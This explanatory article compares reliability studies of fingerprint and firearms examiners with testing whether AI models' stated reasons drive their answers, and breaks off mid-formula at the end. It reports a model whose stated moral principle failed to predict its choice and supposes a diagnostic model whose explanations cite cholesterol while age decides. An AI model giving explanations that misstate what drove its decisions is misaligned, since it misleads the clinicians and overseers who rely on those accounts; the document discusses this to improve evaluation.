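# What forensic examiner reliability studies teach about validating AI systems that state their own criteria

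## What forensic examiners decide and what it means to state a criterion

Forensic examiners who compare fingerprints, or the marks that a gun leaves on ammunition, decide whether two traces come from the same source. A fingerprint examiner asks whether the finger that touched a window also made a print in police files. A firearms examiner asks whether two bullets went through the same barrel. The examiner judges whether the traces agree closely enough and reports a conclusion, usually with some explanation of the basis for it. Researchers have tested how often examiners are right, whether they reach the same conclusion when they compare the same traces again, and whether the features they record predict their conclusions.

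Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also give reasons for their decisions. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can read a patient's record, answer that the patient probably has heart disease, and add that it based this answer on age and chest pain. Like a court relying on an examiner, anyone who relies on the answer cannot see directly whether the stated reasons are the real ones. People who test such systems can use the methods developed in studies of examiners and learn from those studies' mistakes.

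### One fingerprint comparison

A latent print is an accidental copy of the skin's ridges left at a crime scene, often partial and smeared. Examiners compare it with an exemplar, a print taken deliberately from a known person. They usually work in four phases: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (ACE-V). *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors* (2012), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this procedure. An expert working group convened by two US government agencies wrote the report.

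In the analysis phase, the examiner studies the latent print. The ridges flow in a broad pattern, such as a loop, whorl or arch, that many people share. The paths of single ridges distinguish people better, especially the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. Sometimes the pores and the edges of the ridges are visible too. The examiner allows for the effects of pressure, smearing and the surface, and does not go on to compare a print with too little detail.

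During comparison, the examiner puts the exemplar beside the latent print, picks a small group of distinctive features in the latent, and looks for the same group in the exemplar. If one print shows a whorl and the other an arch, the comparison can end in a split second. Otherwise the examiner continues ridge by ridge. Skin stretches and pressure varies, so two impressions of one finger never agree perfectly, and the examiner has to decide which differences distortion can explain. During evaluation, the examiner weighs the similarities and differences to reach a conclusion.

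Verification involves a second examiner, but laboratories define it differently. In some, the second examiner checks the first one's work, while in others the second examiner starts over without knowing the first result. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board counts both as "independent" in its *Best Practice Recommendation for Comparison and Evaluation of Friction Ridge Impressions* (2024), but calls only the second kind blind. It is still unclear whether blind verification works better. OSAC (2025), a US committee organization that drafts forensic standards, still listed this as a research need that September.

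One pair of prints shows how differently examiners can decide under the same procedure. In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) assigned nine practicing examiners a latent print and an exemplar from the same finger. Five judged the latent to have no value for comparison, and a sixth changed to that view after seeing the exemplar. Of the remaining three, one answered "inconclusive" and two made the identification. One of those two had marked eight matching minutiae and two doubtful ones, and rated the comparison very difficult. The researchers had picked many pairs near the borderline, so examiners disagreed more in this experiment than they would in ordinary casework.

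All nine had followed the same steps. ACE-V sets the order of the steps but, as NIST's working group pointed out, it gives no standard to apply at each one. Some examiners say they want eight or twelve matching features, and others use no number. Some exclude a print on a single difference that distortion cannot explain, while others discount differences if there are many similarities. The working group did not conclude from this that examiners are unreliable. People can correctly judge which of two books is heavier without a scale, and testing can show whether examiners do as well without a fixed standard.

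### The conclusions an examiner can report

Forensic examiners who compare two traces traditionally reach one of three conclusions. An identification, which older fingerprint papers call individualization, is the conclusion that the traces share a source. An exclusion, which firearms examiners often call an elimination, is the conclusion that the sources differ. "Inconclusive" means that the examiner found too little to decide either way.

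US fingerprint practice is moving to a scale of five possible conclusions. The 2024 recommendation divides the middle of the scale into "inconclusive with dissimilarities", plain "inconclusive" and "inconclusive with similarities", so that an examiner can report which way the evidence leans. An identification now means that the observations support a common source "substantially" more strongly than different sources, which is a more modest claim than examiners once made. The same board's 2023 draft of the *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions* would forbid examiners to claim a zero error rate, to present their own confidence as a measure of accuracy, or to call an error a "practical impossibility".

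### Sufficiency

Every identification depends on a judgment of sufficiency, meaning that there is enough information for a definite conclusion. Ulery and colleagues separate this judgment into two parts: what the examiner sees in the prints, and how much agreement is enough, given how clear the prints are and how rare their features are. "Neither is standardized", they wrote.

Two examiners can disagree because they find different features or because they apply different thresholds. Suppose both require eight matching minutiae, but one finds nine and the other finds six. Or suppose both find eight, but one requires seven and the other requires twelve. In both cases, the file shows one identification and one "inconclusive". Training examiners to mark features alike would help the first pair but not the second, who need a common threshold.

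The second part has had a recommended number since 2014. Many countries have long required a fixed minimum of matching minutiae (a point standard), which most US agencies gave up. The AAFS Standards Board now recommends that an identification rest on at least eight good-quality minutiae that the examiner documented during analysis. The board says this figure is "not scientifically derived" and came from consensus. An examiner with fewer than eight may still report an identification after extra checks, such as a blind verification. The board's *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions* (2025) specifies the names of the conclusions but not how a laboratory should define or validate its criteria for choosing among them.

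A threshold of eight is also only as consistent as the counting. The 2024 recommendation color-codes the quality of ridge detail to try to standardize what examiners see, but the evidence on counting is discouraging. In a study of 146 examiners and trainees published by the National Institute of Justice (2013), participants varied widely in which features they detected and how they interpreted them. Ulery and colleagues concluded that a recorded count of minutiae is one examiner's interpretation of the prints and cannot be treated as a measurement of them. A draft of the AAFS Standards Board's *Technical Report on the Articulation of the Reasoning and Foundational Principles* (2025) also describes the thresholds themselves as "personally-derived" and able to vary from examiner to examiner, though not arbitrary.

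### The firearms standard: "sufficient agreement"

Firearms examiners compare toolmarks, the scratches and dents that a barrel or a firing pin leaves on softer metal. They first compare class characteristics, which come from a gun's design and so are shared by many guns, and then individual characteristics, which come from random imperfections in one gun's surfaces. Their professional body, the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), states its criterion for an identification in the one-page *Theory of Identification as it Relates to Toolmarks* (2011).

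An examiner may give an opinion of common origin when two toolmarks are in "sufficient agreement". The examiner compares the height or depth, width, curvature and position of the peaks, ridges and furrows in the two marks. The agreement must exceed the best agreement known between marks from different tools and be consistent with the agreement between marks from the same tool. It is then sufficient if the chance that another tool made the mark is "so remote as to be considered a practical impossibility", a phrase the fingerprint draft would forbid. AFTE adds that the interpretation is "subjective in nature" and rests on training and experience.

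This definition includes both parts of sufficiency but gives no unit of measurement for either. According to *Sufficient Agreement and Best Known Nonmatch*, a text from the Firearm Examiner Training course, the benchmark, the best known non-match, is in practice the best one known to "each individual examiner", ideally from the initial training period. Two examiners who have seen different non-matches therefore apply different thresholds under the same rule. Some judges have criticized the standard as circular. OSAC's proposed five-step scale, *Standard Scale of Source Conclusions and Criteria for Toolmark Examinations*, keeps the comparison with known non-matches and leaves the decision to "the examiner's opinion".

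### Three kinds of stated criterion, and their counterparts in AI

A stated criterion is whatever a decision-maker says the decision rests on. It can be a rule given in advance, features recorded for the case, or reasons given afterwards, and each has a counterpart in AI. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides an AI example by testing language models on diagnosing heart disease. One patient is a man in his forties with chest pain unlike angina, normal cholesterol, normal blood pressure and a flat ST segment (part of a heart tracing). The model has to say whether he has heart disease and explain why.

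AFTE's theory and the eight-minutiae recommendation are both rules given in advance. The equivalent for an AI model is a written rubric in its instructions, such as "answer yes if the patient has at least three of these five risk factors." Such a rule applies to every case, but if it relies on a word like "sufficient," it may determine the answer in very few of them.

A fingerprint examiner records features for the case by marking minutiae on the two images. The AAFS board recommends marking them during the comparison and distinguishing features seen during analysis from those first seen beside the exemplar. A model does something similar when it lists the parts of the input it relied on, such as the patient's age and the flat ST segment.

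Reasons given afterwards are those an examiner writes in a report or tells a court. For a model, the equivalent is the self-explanation, a few sentences on why it gave its answer. A model can also write the explanation before the answer, and Mayne and colleagues varied the order at random. Such a reason usually applies to more than one case. If a model's explanation gives age as the deciding factor in its answer about a patient, a reader will expect a different answer for some patient who differs only in age. Mayne and colleagues use this example to illustrate a faithful explanation, one that reflects what drove the decision. If the answer changes between two patients who differ only in age, a faithful explanation should mention age.

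### Four questions about a decision and its criterion

The evidence on examiners and on AI answers four different questions:

1. **Is the conclusion right?** Researchers can score examiners on mated pairs (known to share a source) and nonmated pairs (known not to), and a heart disease model on patients whose diagnosis is known. Casework offers no such check, because nobody there knows the true source.
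2. **Is it repeated?** The same examiner, or the same model, may or may not give the same answer to the same case again. That is repeatability. Agreement between different examiners or different models is reproducibility.
3. **Does the stated criterion predict it?** With examiners, researchers look at whether the recorded features go with the conclusion. With models, they usually look at whether a reader of the explanation can foresee the answer to a similar case.
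4. **Did the criterion produce it?** Here someone has to change the stated reason, leave the rest alone, and see whether the decision changes.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Suppose a heart disease model answers yes for every patient over 60 and no for everyone else, but its explanations always name cholesterol as the deciding factor. In a clinic with 100 patients, 90 are either over 60 with high cholesterol or younger with normal cholesterol. The model gives each patient the same answer every time, and a reader who trusts the explanations and predicts from cholesterol will correctly predict 90 of the 100 answers. But cholesterol does not affect the answers, so an older patient would still get a yes if the cholesterol in their record were lowered. None of this shows how many of the diagnoses are correct, which depends on how well age tracks disease in that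 clinic.

An examiner can also apply a stated rule honestly and still reach inconsistent conclusions. If the rule requires eight minutiae, the examiner may count eight the first time and only seven when examining the same prints months later. Two examiners may also agree and both be wrong. According to the draft technical report from the AAFS Standards Board, examiners have reproduced one another's errors, both in practice and in studies.

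Mayne and colleagues found a real case in which a model's stated reason failed to predict its choice. They gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, on the stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When they swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve, though anyone relying on the principle would have predicted that it would go straight again. The researchers use prediction as their general test of whether explanations are faithful. A failure this plain does count against an explanation, but a successful prediction is weaker evidence for one if the stated factor and the real one mostly occur together, as in the cholesterol example.

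### Where the analogy is weak

A model is far easier to test than a person. Mayne and colleagues ran 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Ulery and colleagues had 170 examiners look at 22 pairs of prints each. They expected the work to take each examiner 8 to 12 hours, allowed about a month for it, and granted many extensions. An examiner may remember a pair from an earlier test, but a model with no stored memory of the earlier run will not, so a tester can give it the same case thousands of times.

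The tester can also change one entry in the patient's record, rewrite the rubric or remove the request for an explanation to investigate what produced the model's answer. Researchers studying examiners can choose prints that differ in clarity or in the number of minutiae, as Ulery's group did, but they cannot remove one minutia from an examiner's mind and watch the examiner reach a conclusion again. The studies of examiners therefore help less with the fourth question than with the other three.

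In another respect, examiners are easier to validate than models. The 170 people in a study may have different blind spots, whereas every copy of a model has the same ones. A model's developer can also replace it within months with a version that nobody has tested.

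## Black-box studies of accuracy

A black-box study tests how often examiners reach the right conclusion, not how they reach it. The best-known study followed the FBI's arrest of Brandon Mayfield in May 2004. The FBI had wrongly attributed a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Mayfield, an American with no connection to the attack. Two years later, an FBI committee recommended black-box testing, as the National Institute of Justice (2022) recounts in *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study*.

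### How the design works

Researchers build test items from prints of known fingers or bullets fired from known guns. Each item ideally includes one sample whose origin is unknown to the examiner and one or more of known origin, according to the paper *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*. Some items are mated, meaning the samples share a source, and the rest are nonmated. Practicing examiners receive a random selection of items, compare the samples and report their conclusions, which the researchers score against the answer key.

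The false positive rate is the share of nonmated comparisons that examiners call identifications, and the false negative rate is the share of mated comparisons that they call exclusions. A study has to report both because, as *The Neglected Error* (2024) points out, an examiner who excluded every pair of bullets would never make a false positive but would be useless. Critics dispute the usual practice of counting inconclusive answers as comparisons but not as errors.

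Black-box studies commonly use two safeguards. In an open-set test, some unknown samples have no matching sample in the set, so examiners cannot find a match by elimination. In a double-blind test, examiners know they are being tested but do not know the correct answers, and scorers do not know whose responses they are scoring.

### Two fingerprint studies

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the study the FBI ran with Noblis, a nonprofit research organization. The 169 participants had a median of ten years' experience. Most were volunteers, but some were encouraged or required by their employers to take part. The researchers made 744 pairs of prints, 520 mated and 224 nonmated, and randomly assigned about 100 to each examiner. Software showed the pairs in a fixed order and did not let examiners go back. Examiners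 had several weeks to complete the test and were told to take the same care as in casework.

The examiners made six false positives in 4,083 nonmated comparisons, or 0.15% (rounded to 0.1% in the paper). False negatives were far more common, at 7.5% of mated comparisons. Most examiners (85%) made at least one, although 65% had said beforehand that they were not aware of having made a wrong exclusion since training. Their difficulty ratings predicted fairly well which exclusions were correct, but they rated 13 of the 450 false negatives "very easy/obvious".

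The FBI has since moved to a larger fingerprint database, where searches can turn up nonmated prints that look more alike. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 test that used exemplars found by searching this database. The researchers assigned 156 examiners 100 pairs each from a pool of 300. Each set had 20 mated and 80 nonmated pairs. The participants did not know this mix, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in their guide to the data, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*.

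The examiners gave 14,224 responses. On mated pairs, 62.6% were identifications and 4.2% were wrong exclusions. On nonmated pairs, 69.8% were exclusions and 0.2% were wrong identifications. In the remaining responses, examiners answered "inconclusive" or judged that the latent print had no value for comparison. The researchers found no evidence that the larger database led to more false identifications.

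The false negative rate fell from 7.5% to 4.2% partly because the two rates were calculated differently. The 2011 rate excludes latent prints that the examiner judged to have no value, while the newer rate includes them. Without them, the newer rate is about 5%.

### How many identifications are wrong

The 2011 false positive rate of 0.1% is a share of nonmated comparisons. The National Institute of Justice explains it as one wrong identification in a thousand, but that would be a share of identifications, which can be much higher. Participants in the 2022 test made about 1,770 correct identifications and 23 false ones (the exact count comes from the description of a podcast about the study, *Episode 282* (2025)). About 1.3% of their identifications were therefore wrong, six times that test's false positive rate.

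That share depends on how many of the pairs are mated. Suppose an examiner with the same error rates works through long candidate lists from a database, and only one pair in 100 is mated. In 10,000 comparisons, the examiner would make about 63 correct identifications from the 100 mated pairs and about 20 false ones from the 9,900 nonmated pairs, so nearly a quarter of the identifications would be wrong. If detectives had instead found the suspects by other means, more of the pairs would probably be mated, and a smaller share of identifications would be wrong even though the examiner was no more skilled.

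### Two firearms studies

*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar test of firearms examiners, run by the FBI and Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory. In the part that measured accuracy, 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases (the metal casings that a gun ejects). Each comparison was between one questioned item and two fired from a single known gun. In about a third of the comparisons, all three items came from the same gun. The researchers chose guns and steel-cased ammunition that tend to produce difficult comparisons, and many of the guns had consecutively made barrels, which can leave similar marks.

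The false positive rate was 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. The false negative rate was 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases. Examiners excluded only 34% of the nonmated bullets and called most of the others inconclusive. Many said they hesitated to exclude a gun they could not test themselves.

Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, reported a study by Noblis and NIST in which 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons. The researchers varied the guns, the ammunition and the damage to the bullets, and the results varied so much that they advise against quoting any overall rate. These conditions changed the results most:

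- **The gun.** Bullets from Glock 17 pistols, whose barrels have rounded "polygonal" rifling instead of conventional grooves, led to far more inconclusive answers.
- **Damage.** The less of the rifling marks a bullet retained, the more often examiners called the comparison inconclusive.
- **Shared class characteristics.** Examiners almost always excluded bullets of different calibers, but they excluded relatively few from two guns of the same make and model. Every false identification involved bullets of the same caliber with the same number and width of grooves.
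- **Ammunition.** Nearly all the wrong exclusions came from comparing a hollow-point bullet with a full-metal-jacket bullet from the same gun.

*Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), a review by the firearms experts and researchers of the Bullet Black Box Working Group, explains that an overall rate depends on how many items of each kind a study includes. If this study had used more Ruger P95D pistols and fewer Glocks, the same examiners would probably have reached correct conclusions more often.

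### Pooled rates and individual examiners

An overall rate also averages over people, and a few of them can account for most of the errors.

| Study | Examiners tested | False positives | Who made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues (2011), fingerprints | 169 | 6 | 5 examiners, one of whom made 2 |
| Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, fingerprints | 156 | 23 | One examiner made 13 |
| Chumbley and colleagues, bullets | 173 | 20 | 10 examiners, of whom 5 made 15 |
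| Chumbley and colleagues, cartridge cases | 173 | 26 | 18 examiners, of whom 6 made 14 |

In the NIST-Noblis bullet study, two of the 49 examiners made more than half of the false identifications.

One examiner in the 2022 fingerprint test made 13 false positives on about 80 nonmated pairs, a rate of about 16%. The other 155 examiners made ten false positives in roughly 11,300 responses, or 0.09%. The published rate of 0.2% is about one-eightieth of that one examiner's rate, and it would have been less than half as high if that person had not volunteered.

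Some bunching of errors would happen by luck even among equally skilled examiners. Chumbley and colleagues therefore checked whether their participants differed by more than chance would explain, and found that they did. Such differences affect how precisely a study can estimate an error rate. For bullets, there were 20 false positives in 2,842 nonmated comparisons, a rate of 0.704%. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.1%, but it assumes that every examiner has the same chance of error.

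The researchers instead used a beta-binomial model. It gives each examiner *i* an error probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The number of errors that examiner makes in *n<sub>i</sub>* comparisons follows a binomial distribution with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. Fitting the model gives an estimated average *p<sub>i</sub>* of 0.656% across examiners, with an interval from 0.305% to 1.42%. The interval is wider because 20 errors by ten people provide less information about examiners in general than 20 errors by 20 people would. The researchers warn that it still does not bound the error rate of any one examiner.

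A court or laboratory would often prefer to know the error rate of the particular examiner, but these tests are too short to measure it. Ulery and colleagues (2011) could not estimate individual false positive rates with any precision. They did find large differences between examiners in other respects. One examiner made no false negatives but identified only 16% of the mated pairs. Another wrongly excluded 34% of the mated pairs.

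Even these figures are not a fair ranking, because random assignment gives some examiners harder pairs. CSAFE, a US research center for forensic statistics, has applied item response theory, a method common in educational testing. The method estimates each examiner's skill and each pair's difficulty together, so a mistake on a pair that most examiners get right lowers the skill estimate more than a mistake on a hard one.

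### Why difficulty has to be reported

In the 2011 fingerprint study, four of the five latent prints that led to false positives came from galvanized metal, though that surface accounted for a much smaller share of the nonmated latents overall. The test might have produced almost no false positives or many, depending on how many of its prints came from that surface.

Researchers often say that their error rates are an upper limit for casework because they chose hard items. The National Institute of Justice says this of the 2011 study, and Chumbley and colleagues suggest it of theirs. Both tests also left out the second examiner who might catch an error in a laboratory. But the claim depends on the participants being typical, and volunteers may not be. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports this objection from critics of the firearms studies. An upper limit on the average error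 rate also doesn't apply to every case. A test that is hard overall can still include many easy pairs, so its average may be too low for a smeared print on metal.

The difficulty of a task can also change after examiners have been tested on it. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites an example from earlier face recognition work by Clothier and colleagues. Examiners who picked a face from a computer's list of candidates did worse when the search algorithm was better, because the wrong faces on the list looked more like the right one. The 2022 fingerprint test found no such increase in false identifications, but nobody could have known that without a test of that kind.

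### What a test with no errors can show

A laboratory might test an examiner on 300 nonmated pairs and find no false positives. The true error rate could still be about 1%. If it is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

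When a study finds no errors in *n* trials, the upper bound on the error rate is close to 3/*n*, provided *n* is reasonably large. If the true error rate were above this bound, a perfect score would happen less than one time in 20. PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US president, likewise noted that the size of a study affects the upper bound on its error rate.

Examiners in the 2011 study each saw 33 nonmated pairs on average. An examiner who made no mistakes on 33 such pairs could still have an underlying false positive rate of almost 9%. To show that one examiner's rate is below 0.1%, a laboratory would need that person to judge about 3,000 nonmated pairs without a mistake, roughly 90 times as many as the average examiner saw in the study.

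The bound also depends on who took the test. Suppose three examiners drawn at random from the 156 in the 2022 study had each compared 100 nonmated pairs. The examiner who made most of the false positives would have been missing from 98% of such groups, so a perfect score from the three would be weak evidence of how many examiners are error-prone.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a paper on AI code review, a second model rejudged 40 decisions and agreed with all of them. The paper notes that the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%, so the check can't support an error rate near 0.5%. That would take about 600 cases. Running the same 40 cases 15 times would produce 600 answers but add no evidence about new cases.

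### An AI system's headline accuracy

A developer who reports that a heart disease model is 98% accurate is reporting the result of a black-box study. Suppose the model misdiagnosed 20 of 1,000 patients, and 15 of those errors were among the 50 patients with a poor-quality heart tracing. The error rate is 30% for those patients and 0.5% for everyone else. In a hospital where half the patients have poor tracings, the same model would be wrong about 15% of the time.

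The 98% also combines two kinds of error. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had heart disease, a model that answered "no" every time would score 98% and miss all of them. The developer therefore has to report the two error rates separately, with the number of patients behind each, and break them down by the conditions that make a case hard. Averaging over several models creates the same problem as the error-prone examiner. If one model makes most of the mistakes, the average error rate is too low for that model and too high for the others, so a hospital needs the figures for the version it will use.

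### What the design leaves untested

Ulery and colleagues (2011) wrote that they were evaluating accuracy and consensus, not trying to "determine or dictate how those decisions are made". If one examiner counts matching minutiae, and another goes by an overall impression and fills in the minutiae afterwards, they get the same score as long as they reach the same conclusions. The score reflects the combined effect of everything that went into those conclusions, so it cannot show whether the criterion either examiner would give in court influenced them.

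Members of the Bullet Black Box Working Group went back to the bullets that had caused the most errors and could explain some of the mistakes, such as the wrong exclusions of bullets of different types. In many cases, though, they could not tell how the examiner had reached the decision, because the study had not required any documentation.

A low error rate on similar cases may be enough for someone deciding whether to trust a conclusion. The criterion behind the conclusion matters more when the new case is unlike those in the test. If a heart disease model cites the heart tracing as its criterion but actually relies on age, its users will watch for the wrong problem. An accuracy test would not reveal this, because deleting every explanation before scoring the answers would not change the result.

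## Inconclusive answers, missing data and tests the examiner knows about

The error rate in a black-box study also depends on how the researchers run the test and score the answers. Examiners call many comparisons inconclusive and leave others unanswered, and they usually know they are taking a test. Critics argue that all of this makes examiners look more accurate than they are.

### One set of answers, three error rates

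Chapnick and colleagues (2020) had 76 firearms examiners, mostly from the United States and Canada, compare cartridge cases on a screen. The examiners looked at three-dimensional scans of marks from the breech face, the part of a gun that the back of the cartridge case slams into on firing. They gave these answers:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mated pairs | 453 | 38 | 0 | 491 |
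| Nonmated pairs | 3 | 254 | 436 | 693 |

The three identifications of nonmated pairs were plainly errors. The error rate for nonmated pairs then depends on how the researchers score the 254 inconclusive answers:

- If inconclusives count as correct, the rate is 3 / 693, or 0.43%.
- If the researchers leave them out, it is 3 / (3 + 436), or 0.68%.
- If they count as errors, it is (3 + 254) / 693, or 37%.

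Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, applied the same rules to the 2011 fingerprint test and to the bullets in the FBI and Ames Laboratory test. They split the firearms examiners into those who had excluded at least one pair on individual characteristics and those who never had.

| Nonmated pairs | Inconclusives correct | Left out | Inconclusives wrong |
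|---|---|---|---|
| Chapnick and colleagues, cartridge cases | 0.43% | 0.68% | 37% |
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Bullets, examiners who made such exclusions | 0.8% | 1.8% | 58% |
| Bullets, examiners who made none | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% in the "left out" column is an artifact of dropping the inconclusive answers. These examiners answered either "identification" or "inconclusive" on nonmated bullets, so without the inconclusives, only their few mistakes remain. Laboratory policy may have kept some of them from answering "exclusion". The FBI, whose own examiners did not take part, forbids exclusions based on individual characteristics unless the examiner has a gun of the same make and model, and other laboratories may have the same policy.

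### Why nonmated pairs get more inconclusive answers

Chapnick's examiners answered "inconclusive" on 7.7% of mated pairs and 37% of nonmated pairs. If they had done so only because the marks were too poor to compare, and the marks were equally poor in both groups, the two rates should have been similar. Because the rates differ, an inconclusive answer is itself evidence about the source. In a test with equal numbers of mated and nonmated pairs, about 83% of these examiners' inconclusive answers would concern nonmated pairs. A juror who took "inconclusive" to mean that the gun might well be the right one would miss evidence in the defendant's favor.

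According to Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*, Smith and Wells found a larger gap when they reanalyzed an experiment with 228 examiners and 1,811 cartridge-case comparisons. Examiners called 32% of nonmated pairs inconclusive but only 1% of mated pairs. Because their answers were otherwise nearly perfect, Smith and Wells concluded that the examiners "almost certainly knew" that most of these inconclusive pairs did not match. Scurich and John disagreed and suggested that examiners had used different decision policies for different brands of gun. Smith and Wells replied that this explanation is inconsistent with the data.

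Inconclusive answers may instead reflect honest uncertainty. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Blind testing in firearms* that marks from one gun can differ because of the ammunition, damage to the bullet or changes in the gun. An examiner who sees different marks therefore has to rule out these causes before excluding the gun, and may be unable to. But under a laboratory policy against exclusions, an examiner may be fairly sure that the guns differ and still have to report "inconclusive".

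Fingerprint examiners show the opposite pattern. Luby and Kadane found that in the 2011 test, answers of "inconclusive" or "no value" were 2.2 times as common on mated pairs as on nonmated pairs. For bullets in the FBI and Ames test, they were a third as common on mated pairs. The two disciplines may have different habits, but the researchers also chose their test items differently, and we cannot separate the two explanations with these data.

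### The case for each scoring rule

Most firearms studies count inconclusives as correct, or at least not as errors. AFTE's rules allow the answer, and a mangled bullet may lack the detail needed for a definite one. Neuman and colleagues compare this to the detection limit of a blood test, below which a laboratory cannot say whether a drug is present. They say that if examiners had to choose between identification and exclusion, some would make errors they now avoid. They add that an inconclusive answer could also be an error if the evidence was good enough for a definite one.

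Khan and Carriquiry (2023) report in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* that Collaborative Testing Services, a company that sells proficiency tests, scored inconclusives as errors until about 1998. Citing an expert's court testimony, they write that high error rates in firearms tests seem to have contributed to the change. The obvious objection to counting inconclusives as correct is that an examiner can get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time. Two examiners who reach different conclusions about the same pair can also both be marked correct if one of them says "inconclusive".

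Arkes and Koehler argue that inconclusives should be left out of the error rate, because an examiner who gives one has made no claim that could be false. The rate then describes only definite conclusions. But examiners can improve their scores by calling the hardest pairs inconclusive. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on medical tests also calls it "inappropriate" to discard unclear results.

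Others, including Dror and Scurich, and Dorfman and Valliant in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, treat inconclusives as potential errors. Every pair has a true answer, and an inconclusive examination has failed to find it. The statistician Maria Cuellar told Undark that a student who answered "inconclusive" on her exam would not get credit for it. Counting inconclusives as errors is fair when scoring the whole process, from the gun to the report, but harsh on an examiner who received a crushed fragment. Researchers could also push the error rate as high as they liked by adding more such fragments to the test.

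Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, recommend the FDA's procedure, in which researchers score every inconclusive first as an identification and then as an exclusion to get a range of error rates. For the cartridge cases in the FBI and Ames test, this puts the false positive rate between 0.92% and 51.4% and the false negative rate between 1.76% and 25.6%. These ranges show how much the inconclusives matter, but they are too wide to help anyone decide whether to trust an identification.

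Luby and Kadane try to narrow the range by asking who or what the inconclusives go with. Suppose eight examiners each judge the same four pairs, and a quarter of all the answers are inconclusive. In one version, two examiners answer "inconclusive" on everything and the other six never do. In another, all eight answer "inconclusive" on one particular pair and never on the others. The examiners seem responsible in the first version and the test item in the second. Luby and Kadane calculate how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners (*V*<sub>E</sub>) and between items (*V*<sub>I</sub>), and attribute this share of the inconclusives to the examiners:

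*V*<sub>E</sub> / (*V*<sub>E</sub> + *V*<sub>I</sub>)

The share is 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. Real examiners receive different sets of items, so the researchers also fit a statistical model that jointly estimates each examiner's tendency and each item's difficulty. Firearms examiners varied more than fingerprint examiners. Some firearms examiners never gave an inconclusive answer on the bullets, while others gave one more than 90% of the time. Every fingerprint examiner gave an inconclusive answer at least 25% of the time, and most did so about 50% of the time.

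However, the method can only detect disagreement. If every examiner had learned to call a certain type of bullet inconclusive even though its marks were good enough for an exclusion, the formula would attribute those inconclusive answers to the bullets rather than the examiners.

A better approach is to ask examiners what they would have said. Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) had 77 firearms examiners first judge how strongly the marks supported one source or the other, and only then say whether they would have reported the comparison as inconclusive. Researchers can then check whether the opinions behind the inconclusive answers were mostly right.

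### Volunteers

Critics also object to the use of volunteer examiners. As far as Khan and Carriquiry could find, every black-box study had relied on them. In many fields, people who volunteer for research differ from those who don't, and less confident examiners may have stayed away from these studies.

The FBI and Ames test also had entry requirements. According to a description that Khan and Carriquiry quote, it admitted only AFTE members who worked in accredited public laboratories in the United States. The researchers collected the résumés of 60 firearms experts from a legal database and found that only 38% were both AFTE members and publicly employed, although courts require neither. They acknowledge that the 60 were not a random sample. They argue that the requirements probably favored better examiners, since accredited laboratories have to test their staff.

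Monson, Smith and Peters (2023) replied to this kind of criticism in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, their journal report on the same FBI and Ames test. They agree that they used a "sample of convenience", though they describe a wider pool that left out only the self-employed. Rules protecting human research subjects required them to tell the examiners about the study, and nobody can be made to do that much extra work. They say there is no empirical basis for assuming that volunteers perform better.

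Nobody has yet shown whether examiners who volunteer for these studies have different error rates from those who don't. Researchers who want to apply a study's error rate to all examiners need to show that the rates are similar. Khan and Carriquiry suggest inviting examiners chosen at random from professional membership lists. Some would still refuse, but researchers would at least know how many.

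### Unanswered comparisons

Many volunteers drop out or complete only part of the test. Khan and Carriquiry analyzed a study of palm prints by Eldridge and colleagues (2021), one of the few to release enough data. Of 328 examiners who enrolled, only 185 reached a conclusion on any nonmated pair, so 44% contributed nothing to the false positive rate. Those 185 should have judged 4,070 nonmated pairs but reached conclusions on 2,560, so 37% were missing. These figures count inconclusive answers as conclusions and prints that an examiner judged unsuitable as missing.

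Missing answers do little harm to an error rate if they are missing by chance. They bias it if examiners skip the pairs they would have got wrong. Suppose *e* is the true error rate, *m* is the share of all answers that are missing, and *s* is the chance that an examiner skips a pair on which he or she would have made an error. The study will then find an error rate of about

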